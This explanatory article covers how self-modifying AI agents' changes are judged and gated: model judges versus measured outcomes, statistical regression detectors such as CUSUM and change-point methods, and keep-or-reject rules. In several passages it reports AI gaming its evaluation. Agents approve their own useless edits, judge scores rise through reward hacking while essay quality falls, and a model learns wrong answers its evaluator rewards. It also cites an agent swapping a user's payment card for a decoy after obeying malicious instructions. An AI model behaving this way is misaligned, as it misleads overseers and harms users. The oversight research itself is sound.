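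Park and Choi then gave the same gates a task on which they expected the measurement to lose its advantage. The page now had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. Every gate received these five requirements, and anyone could check whether the page met them by reading it.

The second model made no false acceptances on this task. Once the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and the second model correctly rejected these edits as adding nothing. The agent's own verdict still failed, since half of the edits it accepted did not help.

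An earlier version of the judge had a false-acceptance share of 0.17 on this task. It had received shortened files and no comparison with the live page, so it sometimes accepted an edit because the page met the requirements, even though the edit had not improved the page. The errors disappeared when Park and Choi supplied the full files and the comparison.

They conclude that a judge fails when the evidence of success lies outside what it can read. The control supports this, but it changed other things besides where the evidence was. The judge also received the exact scoring rule, and counting five items is far easier than predicting how visitors will behave. The bad edits were harmless extras here, whereas in the signup task they lowered the score. The control does show that the judge wasn't simply careless or unable to compare two versions of a page.

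The result fits other work on tasks with visible answers. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, which found that model judges are good at spotting cheating in code, where a judge can usually see the cheating by reading the code.

### How much the experiment can support

This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per gate. The share of accepted edits that did not help ranged from 0.50 to 0.67 across runs when the agent judged its own edits and from 0.33 to 0.67 when the judge model did, so the ranges overlap. The evidence that the agent approved everything is much stronger than any evidence that the judge was better than the agent.

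Park and Choi wrote down their hypotheses before measuring but did not complete the step that would have frozen them. They also changed the definition of their main measure. The draft counted an accepted edit as an error only if signups stayed exactly the same. All three gates score 0 under that definition, because every unhelpful edit that the first two accepted in the signup task had lowered signups. The new definition also counts those losses and is clearly better, since a harmful edit is worse than a useless one. But the main result depends entirely on a definition that they had not fixed beforehand. They disclose the change and report both versions.

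A larger doubt is that the result depends on the weights chosen for the simulated world. Those weights made testimonials unhelpful, and with other weights the agent and the judge would have made fewer mistakes. Park and Choi accept that the size of the gap is specific to their simulator, but they defend its direction by citing research on real online experiments. By some reports, around two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible made no difference or did harm in such experiments.

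A test on real websites gave a similar result. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of two versions of a page and asked it to pick the one that had won a real A/B test, which shows each version to a random group of visitors. Its agreement with the results of 330 tests was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant winners, agreement was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive model, did no better on the 159 tests that both judged.

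Fifteen human experts also matched the real results no better than chance, though they agreed with one another fairly often. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, so the mostly negative findings are more credible. The judge seemed more accurate when its repeated votes agreed strongly. A follow-up on new tests did not reproduce this, but it had only 33 unanimous calls, too few to settle the question.

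*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more optimistic result, describing a framework that predicted the conclusions of field experiments with 78% accuracy on average. The framework was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%. A gate that used such predictions would need a way to identify in advance which conclusions belong to which group. Raw accuracy can also overstate a predictor's skill. Dooskin notes that on published collections of A/B tests, always choosing the new page is right 75–85% of the time.

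### The removed email check

One of the judge's three false rejections was probably a good decision. The agent had removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and simulated signups rose by 7. The judge rejected the edit because it would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted only signups, so the analysis treated the edit as a real improvement and the rejection as an error.

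Most companies would want to know whether those extra accounts belonged to real people. If the edit counts as harmful, the judge wrongly rejected 2 of 7 helpful edits instead of 3 of 8, and its likelihood ratio rises from about 1.6 to 2.0. That is still weak evidence, but in a study this small, one questionable label can change the result this much.

The self-judged run above has the same problem. Its rise from 95 to 104 came from removing a verification step, so even its peak may overstate the improvement. The measurement gate would have accepted such an edit every time, and some of the 113 signups in its run may have come from similar edits.

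This is the systematic error *B* in the earlier equation, and isolation can't remove it. The agent couldn't alter the count, and the count was accurate, but it measured a proxy. The judge did better here because it could use general knowledge about what signups are for. That is a reason to let a judge raise objections even when a measurement makes the decision, or to count only users who confirm their address.

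### Access to evidence and the quality of the judge

Park and Choi argue that what an evaluator can see matters more than how good it is. Their experiment tests only half of this claim. They tried one strong judge without access to the signup count, but they did not give any model judge that access or compare judges of different strengths.

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) ran the missing comparison on a related problem, detecting harm that an agent did to files, browser profiles and desktop systems. They kept the judge model fixed and changed what it could inspect. One version read the record of the agent's actions, and another used tools to examine the state the agent left behind.

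Of 127 confirmed harms, the judge given the record caught 60% and the judge given the resulting state caught 78%. In one case the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy. The record showed only that the agent had saved a card, but the browser profile showed that the original was gone.

But the judge with the record caught 10 harms that the other judge missed, mostly cases where the agent had obeyed a malicious instruction without leaving a trace. At least one of the two judges raised an alarm for 86% of the harms. Inspecting the state also produced more false alarms on harmless desktop runs, 14 out of 86 compared with 6.

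Setia and colleagues also gave one judge both the record and the state. It missed more harms than the judge that saw only the state, and on the desktop tasks it made about half as many tool calls. Apparently it treated the record as sufficient and so did less checking itself.

Reading the state directly did better in other comparisons too. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks of an application's data agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge using screenshots agreed on 95. Some of the mistakes made in the tasks were tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. *AJ-Bench* (2026) finds that model judges are substantially more accurate when they can inspect the environment with tools.

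However, access to the evidence is not always enough. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a judge that missed 12 of 27 safety violations when it read only the agent's transcript. With the server's complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Evidently, a judge can have the evidence somewhere in a long input and still fail to find it or see why it matters. Fixed rules did better where someone could write them.

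Better judges can also resist misleading material. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested judges of AI-generated video that received both the clip and the generating agent's account of it. Three openly available models accepted 78–90% of clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. The leading closed models based their verdicts on the clip, not the account. Withholding the account improved the weaker judges' verdicts.

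In the signup task, unlike the tasks that involve judging video or files, the result does not exist before the page goes live. Even a judge with unlimited read access could not look up how many signups a new page will bring. Somebody has to run the page, on real visitors or in a simulation, and count the signups.

### Scores that rise while quality does not

A judge adequate for a single decision can become less reliable when a system keeps revising its work to raise that judge's score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. One copy of the model scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. Human readers with a humanities background then scored every version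 by the same criteria, without knowing its history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were also improving by the end.

When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the conversation history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being a bad judge of essays. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

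More recent evidence on writing is mildly encouraging. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a model accepted or rejected revisions to written work, and a separate scoring model outside the loop compared each revision with its draft. When the first model had 8 billion parameters, the scorer rated 71% of the accepted revisions above their drafts, and 51% of the rejected ones. The scorer is also a model, though, so both may favor some qualities that human readers don't.

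Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a much larger gap when a small model trained on its own verdicts. The model answered school math problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and learned from the ones it had approved. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Larger models and models from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When it could reason step by step, the gap between approved and correct answers was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

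A change of procedure largely stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. The judge received no new evidence, so the improvement came entirely from how it used the evidence it already had.

Together with the five-requirement task, this gives three fairly precise conditions for relying on a model judge. The material the judge reads must be enough to determine whether the change worked. The judge must also have the criteria for success, and it must work out the answer independently instead of rating how convincing the proposal looks. A change meant to make a known set of calculations come out right can meet all three conditions, but a change to a signup page fails the first.

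Even then, some outside checking is worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own evaluations and at first became more accurate. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator scored highly. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

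## External signals and how a regression detector reads them

The outside measurement in Park and Choi's simulated website was immediate and noise-free, which is rare in real systems. The company behind an airline agent can run tests, inspect the booking database, watch the agent's error logs or wait to see whether customers return. After a change, one of these signals can improve while another worsens, and all of them vary by chance. A regression detector is a procedure that compares measurements with a baseline and raises an alarm when they have worsened by more than chance would explain.

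### What each signal can show

In this table, delay is the time between the agent's work and a usable measurement, and coverage is the part of the work the signal applies to.

| Signal | Delay | Noise | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | Minutes | Low, apart from variation in the agent's answers | Behaviour that somebody wrote a test for | Faults outside the tests |
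| Replay of recorded cases | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Situations that somebody saved | New situations, and whatever the recording left out |
| Final state of a database | Seconds | Low | Tasks with a known correct end state | Damage elsewhere, and bad conduct on the way to a correct result |
| Live error rate | Seconds to minutes | Moderate, because errors are rare and come in clusters | All traffic | Wrong answers that cause no error |
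| Latency and cost | Seconds | High, because a few long tasks dominate | All traffic | Whether the work was any good |
| Repeated requests | Minutes to hours | High | Users who try again | Users who give up or don't notice the fault |
| Return visits | Days | High | Most users, after a wait | Why the user came back |
| User ratings | Minutes to days | High | The few users who give one | Faults that users can't see |

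Tests and database checks have little noise, but they can miss a bad process when the result is correct. In *READY or Not* (2026), agents had to reach one of four verdicts on each case, and 21.9% of 12,000 runs contained a disqualifying fault in how the agent worked. Some of those runs still reached the right verdict, and counting them as failures lowered success rates by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system.

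Replay can cover more of the agent's work, as long as the recordings are realistic. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how Datadog, a monitoring software company, tests an agent that investigates outages. The team first tried rerunning live investigations, but the environment changed between runs and the data expired. They then built snapshots of past incidents, each with a known cause that the agent cannot see.

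The early snapshots kept only the data connected with the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. When the team rebuilt them to include unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The team also had to discard many old cases. Even with good snapshots, the choice of cases matters. A new reasoning strategy looked excellent on a small subset of the incidents but was a regression on the full set.

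Live signals cover real work but need more interpretation. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) studied SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their team operates. Their data covered 1,136 real users in 4,393 sessions, with 8,537 turns (each a request and the agent's response). The agent failed to deliver an answer on 3.6% of turns. Those same failures affected 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users, so a company can compare two failure rates only if both use the same unit.

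Unexpectedly, very low latency was a sign of failure. A normal answer usually took about 50 seconds. Among answers that arrived within five seconds, 38.7% were failures, compared with at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds. A detector that flagged only slow answers would treat an increase in these quick failures as an improvement.

After the agent failed a turn, the user's next message repeated the request in 51.5% of cases, compared with 12.6% after a successful turn. But the keyword rule that Ren and Ahn used to find repeats missed more than half of those that a language model identified. On public conversations with a different assistant, it missed almost four in five. A low count of repeated requests can therefore just mean that the rule doesn't match how people phrase them.

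Return visits were misleading. Users came back within seven days 79.1% of the time after a failure and 60.4% after a success, because many were returning to try the same thing again. A company that measured satisfaction by return visits would have preferred the version that failed more often. Ren and Ahn found this by checking whether the metric improved when the agent's more basic performance got worse, which it should not.

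They then excluded returns that repeated the earlier request. The return rate became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, with overlapping confidence intervals. As they acknowledge, the new definition removes the returns that are common after failures, so part of this reversal is automatic.

Error logs alone would also have missed most of the suspected problems. Ren and Ahn had language models examine 107 sessions, chosen to include many difficult ones. Their combined checks flagged 55, but the rules based on delivery errors flagged only six. The other flags depend partly on the models' judgments, which no human had checked against a reference set, so 55 is not a confirmed count of bad sessions.

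### From a baseline to an alarm

Whatever the signal, a basic detector works in four steps.

1. Choose a baseline. This could be the incumbent's results on a set of recorded tasks, or its live results over an earlier period.
2. Compare. Collect the same measurement for the candidate and calculate the difference.
3. Set a threshold. Decide how often a false alarm is acceptable, then work out how large a difference chance alone would produce that often.
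4. Raise an alarm if the measured loss exceeds the threshold. The gate's own rules determine what happens next.

The baseline is easy to get wrong in a system that changes often. Suppose ten successive changes each lower the success rate by half a percentage point. If the detector compares each version only with the one before it, it will probably miss every loss, even though they add up to five points. Keeping an old version as a second baseline makes the total loss visible.

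Software companies learned about thresholds by testing whether a new version made a program slower. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes such tests at MongoDB, a database company. MongoDB's original detector compared each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release. By default, it raised an alarm if performance had changed by more than 10%.

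That threshold didn't suit all the tests. Some fluctuated by 20% or more without any change in the software, while others were so steady that a much smaller movement indicated a real change. Over five months the detector produced 2,393 tickets. Staff reduced these to 160, of which 24 were useful, about 1% of the original total.

The usual solution is to divide the measured loss by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose the incumbent succeeds in 80% of 400 runs and the candidate in 76% of 400 separate runs. The combined success rate is 78%, so

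*standard error = √[0.78 × 0.22 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.029*

*z = (0.80 − 0.76) / 0.029 ≈ 1.4.*

A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags a regression only when *z* is above 1.645, so this detector does not flag one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least four points in this direction would appear about 9% of the time.

Silence here is poor evidence that the candidate is safe. If its true success rate really is four points lower, a test with 400 runs of each version raises an alarm only about 39% of the time. This probability is the test's power. To raise it to 80%, each version needs

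*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,320 runs.*

The 0.842 comes from the 80% power, just as 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so catching a drop of two points instead of four would take about 5,100 runs per version. If each task takes the agent an hour, that many runs may take more compute than the improvement is worth.

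With very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial loss can pass the threshold for statistical significance. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests of agents, therefore reports a regression only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum size chosen in advance. If the airline doesn't care about a loss of a tenth of a percentage point, the detector shouldn't report it.

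### Getting more from the same number of runs

A cheaper way to gain sensitivity is often to run both versions on the same tasks. Tasks that both versions pass, or that both fail, then drop out of the comparison. If *b* tasks pass only with the incumbent and *c* pass only with the candidate, McNemar's test uses

*z = (b − c) / √(b + c).*

Take 400 tasks again, with success rates of 80% and 76%. Suppose the versions get different results on 40 tasks, of which 28 pass only with the incumbent and 12 only with the candidate. Then *z* is 16/√40, or about 2.5, which is enough for an alarm. If they had differed on 120 tasks, with the same net loss of 16, *z* would be only about 1.5, and pairing would have helped very little. Pairing works best when a version tends to get the same result on repeated attempts at a task and the change affects only a few tasks.

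McNemar's test detects a net loss, so it would have missed the damage from Wang and Qi's prompt edits, which broke about as many tasks as they repaired (*z* of only about 0.3). Identifying which tasks a change broke requires running each task several times, because a single failure may be bad luck. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test also treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so its result does not show how much a second run would differ. The researchers repeated some of their configurations to find out.

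Another way to reduce noise is to measure a smaller part of the system. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's detector for performance losses in live services. The smallest loss it can detect is proportional to √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the variance of the measurements and *n* is the number of measurements. Meta reduces σ² by measuring processor use in each subroutine instead of the whole service. An increase of 0.005 percentage points in the whole service's processor use is too small to distinguish from noise, but if it all comes from a subroutine that used 0.1% of the processor, that subroutine's use rises by 5%.

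Measuring subroutines separately can cause false alarms. When programmers move code from one subroutine to another, the second uses more resources although the total is the same. Moves like this accounted for 34% of the apparent subroutine regressions at Meta, so the detector also checks the total for the surrounding group of subroutines. An agent's operators face a similar tradeoff when they measure, for example, refunds and cancellations separately. They can find a loss that the average hides, but each category contains fewer runs.

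Each additional category or metric is also another chance of a false alarm. With seven independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance that at least one raises an alarm when nothing has changed is

*1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.*

Lowering the false-alarm rate for each metric to about 0.7% brings the total back to 5%, but the detector then misses more real losses. Testing a long series of candidates adds more chances of error in the same way.

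### Slow declines and changes at an unknown date

A test on one batch of runs suits a single candidate. In live use, a decline can build up over many days without any one day looking unusual, and nobody knows beforehand when it will start. The CUSUM method, short for cumulative sum, adds up small losses until together they are too large to ignore. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the rule for detecting an increase as

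*Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)*, with *U₀ = 0*.

*Xᵢ* is the newest measurement, μ₀ is the baseline average and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *U* exceeds a limit, *h*. By default, the statistics package JMP sets *K* to half the shift the user wants to detect.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks a day and normally fails 20% of them. The standard deviation of its daily failure rate from chance alone is about four percentage points. To detect a rise of four points, the rule uses a *K* of 2 and an *h* of 16, or four standard deviations. Each day it adds the failure rate in percent minus 22 to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative.

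| Day | Failures (%) | Added to the total | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 26 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 25 | +3 | 10 |
| 8 | 26 | +4 | 14 |
| 9 | 24 | +2 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 | +3 | 19: alarm |

No single day is remarkable, but by day 10 the total has passed the limit. Without the reset to zero, a long run of good days would offset a later decline and delay its detection.

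Engineers usually choose *h* by the average run length, the expected number of measurements before an alarm. According to the documentation of SAS, another statistics package, the average run length should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. If the daily rates are independent and roughly normal, the settings above give a false alarm about once in 340 days and detect a four-point rise after about eight days on average. A simple daily limit with equally few false alarms would need to be set at about 31% and would take about 25 days to detect the same rise.

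CUSUM needs a known baseline and raises an alarm as the data arrive. Change-point methods instead search a recorded series and estimate where, if anywhere, its behaviour changed. MongoDB replaced its 10% rule with one of these methods, E-Divisive means. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the history in two and picks the split with the largest difference between the two sides. It then shuffles the results many times to test whether random order would produce an equally large difference. If not, it records a change and repeats the search on each side.

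Over three months, the method flagged 178 software revisions for staff to review, 126 of which matched a ticket. It also flagged sudden improvements, some of which turned out to be bugs, such as the program no longer performing an important check.

The disadvantage is delay. The algorithm needs several results after a change, so a typical alert arrived five or six days after the regression, and the algorithm could miss a loss that somebody fixed quickly. An agent that rewrites itself every night could make several more changes before the alert, each building on the faulty one.

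Many changes in live data are real but temporary. Yoon and colleagues report that ordinary change-point detection would have a 99.7% false-positive rate at Meta, because server failures, maintenance and load spikes temporarily shift the measurements. FBDetect therefore divides recent data into up to three windows. It uses the oldest as the baseline, looks for a change in the next with a CUSUM-based search, and then tests whether that change is statistically significant. The newest window, if configured, helps show whether the change has lasted. Other filters remove regular cycles, such as busy evenings.

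Every detection method needs tuning. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, compared 12 methods on 1,500 series of performance measurements from three large systems. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of changes it found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. The 0.90 is an upper bound, because the researchers used the right answers to choose those settings.

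Those right answers came from 14 experts, who often disagreed. At least two experts agreed on 3,286 changes, but at least five agreed on only 618. In about 4% of labelling tasks, the experts thought it was impossible to tell changes from noise.

### Finding out what caused the change

An alarm after a new rule goes live does not prove that the rule caused the loss. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and three quarters of requests are easy. Its overall success rate is 80%. If a holiday rush lowers the easy share to 65%, the rate falls to 76% without any change in the agent. With enough runs, a before-and-after test would correctly detect the drop, and the agent's operators could easily blame whichever rule they had just added.

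The model can change too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a deployed system that may drift, including document retrieval, tools and user feedback.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three overlapping changes. On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, they introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, they added a prompt instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages.

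Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce.

The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt to measure the contribution of each, a method called ablation, using a broader set of tests than before. One of those tests showed a 3% drop. In this case, the noisy user reports covered problems that the cleaner signals missed.

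A practitioner's log from the same weeks, though not a controlled study, shows how easily a plausible cause can mislead. In *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days*, timetobuildbob reports that an outcome-based grade for Claude Code sessions fell from 0.712 to 0.655 while the length limit was in force. Over the same days, a model judge's score for the sessions rose from 0.604 to 0.716. According to the log, the judge may have scored shorter messages higher, but somebody may also have changed the judge in mid-April.

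According to the log, the length limit caused the fall in the grade. But the grade was even lower, at 0.640, in the three days after Anthropic removed the limit. Anthropic had also released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the day it introduced the limit, so a switch of model could explain part of the fall. The operator has since built a detector that compares the last three days with a 14-day baseline. It would have raised an alarm on the old data within two or three days, but it could not have distinguished between these causes.

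Changes in the measuring instrument are just as confusing. *The detector got better. The system didn't get worse* (Iskander, 2026) is a log by an AI agent that searches its own failures every week for patterns. After three weeks with no recorded failures, it found six in one week. The agent attributes the increase to new checks in the program that validates its output, not to a decline in its work. This too is an anecdote, but anyone who adds a check in the same week as a new rule will face the same ambiguity.

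Running both versions at the same time removes most of these problems. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the standard practice for software, which is to deploy a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluate it there, using the rest of the service as the control. If users are randomly assigned to versions, a holiday rush, a new model or a stricter check affects both groups, and the difference between them still estimates the effect of the change.

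Replaying recorded traffic is another way to compare the two versions fairly. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) describes a system called ServiceLab, which tests suspect changes by replaying past live traffic in A/B experiments, and another called FBDetect, which monitors the services in production. A paired replay controls for traffic almost perfectly because both versions receive identical cases, but it can't account for requests that people started making after the recording.

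When a simultaneous comparison is impossible, a fixed reference can at least reveal a fault in the measurement. MongoDB runs some workloads whose results should never change. If one does, staff distrust everything from that test run and repeat it. An agent's operators could also regularly rerun an old, frozen version on the same tasks. If its score changes, the model, the environment or the scoring has probably changed.

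Without such a control, an improvement after a change is only a correlation. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in large computer systems and updates its own skills, subject to replay and human approval. The quality of its work was 20–40% higher for the updated skills. The paper calls this an early association and does not claim that the updates caused it.

### A detector tested on its own mistakes

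Ren and Ahn also checked whether their measurements and their detector worked, and both needed fixing. Of the first 120 sessions they sampled, 13 came from one internal test account. A keyword rule meant to find the Chinese word for "human" mostly matched the term for "artificial intelligence", which begins with the same two characters. Two Claude models judged whether the agent had overstated its claims. One raised 53 flags and the other 15, so Ren and Ahn dropped this measure until they could define it better.

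The most serious fault was that the software, to save money, passed only the beginning and end of each long answer to the models that evaluated it. For a typical deep report, that was about 6% of the text. When the evaluators received 20 of these reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports without internal contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

Some measurement errors do little harm in a comparison because they affect both versions equally. This one would have done more harm, because a candidate that contradicted itself more often in the middle of its reports would have scored the same as the incumbent, no matter how many runs were compared.

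To measure false alarms, Ren and Ahn randomly split their users into two halves 4,000 times. Everyone had used the same agent, so any alarm was false. They checked seven metrics and counted an alarm whenever a metric's *z*, calculated from individual turns, was at least 2 in either direction. At least one metric gave a false alarm in 98% of the splits.

Seven independent tests at that threshold should raise at least one false alarm only about 28% of the time. The remaining false alarms occurred because turns from the same person are not independent. A user who tends to repeat requests does so many times, so a few heavy users can shift the rate for a whole half of the split. The repeated-request metric alone raised a false alarm in 76% of splits.

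For delivery failures, the figure was 36%. If the chance differences are roughly normal, their variance was almost five times what the standard formula assumes, and 1,000 turns gave about as much information as 200 independent ones. The earlier calculation of 1,320 runs also assumes independence, so a company that applied it to live turns from repeat users would collect far too few turns.

Ren and Ahn then changed the test to treat each user's turns as a group, and used half of the splits to set a separate threshold for each metric. On the other half, the seven metrics together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. Both halves used the same users and period, though, so the result doesn't guarantee an equally low rate next month.

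To find out what the detector could catch, Ren and Ahn planted faults in the logs of one half of the users. They blanked some answers, repeated some requests, inserted unwanted sentences and templates, and increased the response times. They tested each kind of fault 300 times at each of several strengths.

| Metric | Normal level | Smallest rise that the detector caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
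| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed deep reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time, normal answers | 40 seconds | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Unrequested mention of the operating company | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| File template used in the wrong place | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

The failure rate would have to almost double before the detector reliably caught the change. Repeated requests distinguished failures from successes well in individual turns, but they varied so much from user to user that they were nearly useless for comparing versions. Detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many users, which would be hard to get for a product with around a thousand.

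Even these limits may be optimistic. The planted faults fell on users at random, whereas a real fault might affect only one kind of request. The test also left out answer quality, which the detector could measure only in occasional samples. Ren and Ahn had not yet used the detector on a real release.

Thresholds that work for one agent may fail for another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on one model and then applied to a different model doing matched tasks. It separated healthy from faulty runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.527) and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM settings developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 declining conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with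 a third.

Each change that a self-modifying agent accepts can alter what counts as normal behaviour, so a regression detector calibrated on an earlier version may become unreliable. The agent's operators can recalibrate the detector on the new version, but if that version is slightly worse, the detector will then treat the worse performance as normal. To avoid this, they can use the new version's results to estimate how much the measurements vary, but still compare the average result with an older version's.

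## Rules for keeping, rejecting and undoing a change

A regression detector can show that something got worse, but a gate also needs a rule for what to do about it. Self-modifying systems usually write a change in response to one failure, and fixing that failure can damage something else. Many gates therefore accept a change only if it improves the result on the case that prompted it and does not worsen any protected case by more than a fixed margin.

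### The two conditions

Tayebati and colleagues define their rule through replays. Each replay receives scores between 0 and 1 on several metrics, such as task completion and the correctness of tool calls. For case *i* and metric *j*, let

*Δᵢⱼ = score with the new rule − score recorded when the software saved the case.*

If *t* is the metric that the rule is meant to improve, the gate keeps the rule only if

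*Δᵢₜ ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed case, and*

*Δᵢⱼ > −0.05 for every replayed case and every metric.*

Suppose the airline agent's new rule, "confirm before any cancellation", raises task completion by 0.10 on the case where the agent had cancelled a booking without asking. In a protected case, the customer had already confirmed, and the extra question lowers the score by 0.06. The gate rejects the rule because 0.06 is more than the margin of 0.05. It would reject the rule even if the gain were 0.50, because no gain can make up for a loss beyond the margin. If the loss were 0.04, the gate would keep the rule.

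Before a rule reaches this test, the software has to find a failure and save it. It tracks the agent's best score so far on task completion and coherence. It flags a stall if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is below 0.5. It flags a drop if the score falls more than 0.15 below the best. It then checks the latest turn's tool calls and their arguments, along with any direct signal of success, and saves the session for replay only if one of these is also poor. A session that failed on one metric still counts as protected on the metrics it passed.

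The agent stores the rules it writes in separate files and opens them as needed, so its standing instructions contain only an index. For each candidate, the software replays at most three failed cases of the same kind and at most two protected cases.

Other gates protect groups of cases instead of single ones. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a gate that sets a minimum pass rate for each category of task. It enforces this minimum exactly on the cases it runs, but can only make it probable on the cases it leaves out. The gate in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) requires a minimum gain on the current batch of tasks and limits how much performance can drop on any recent batch.

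### Repairs that broke something else

Based on replay results, Tayebati and colleagues' gate kept 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not improved their target. The other 211 had improved it but made something else worse, in one case lowering task completion by 0.60. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Each round included at most two protected cases, so the gate probably missed other damage.

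However, some of the 211 rules may have been harmless and only looked harmful by chance. The gate compares each replay with an old score instead of running the incumbent again. The software saved failed cases because they had scored badly, so a second attempt would often score higher even without a new rule. Metrics count as protected because they had scored well, so a second attempt would on average score somewhat lower. Together, these effects make a rule look as if it fixed one thing and broke another.

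The second condition also involves many comparisons, each of which could raise a false alarm. Five cases with four metrics each give 20 scores. If each score had an independent 5% chance of falling by 0.05 by chance, the gate would reject about 64% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not replay rules repeatedly to see how often the verdict would change. Their result is good evidence that local repairs often cause damage elsewhere, but 55% is not a reliable estimate of how often.

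Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, avoid the problem with old scores by running the incumbent again. Their agents work with simulated medical records and learn skills, which are short written instructions that the agent receives with its task. The test set contains up to 18 cases that the agent had failed and 18 that it had passed. When the incumbent repeats them, *F₀* of the earlier failures now pass and *R₀* of the earlier passes now fail. The candidate's results on the same cases give *F* and *R*. The gate accepts the candidate only if

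*(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0* and *R ≤ R₀*.

If the incumbent passes four of the old failures by luck, a candidate that also passes four has repaired nothing. A candidate that passes seven has a net gain of three, but the gate still rejects it if it fails more of the old passes than the incumbent did.

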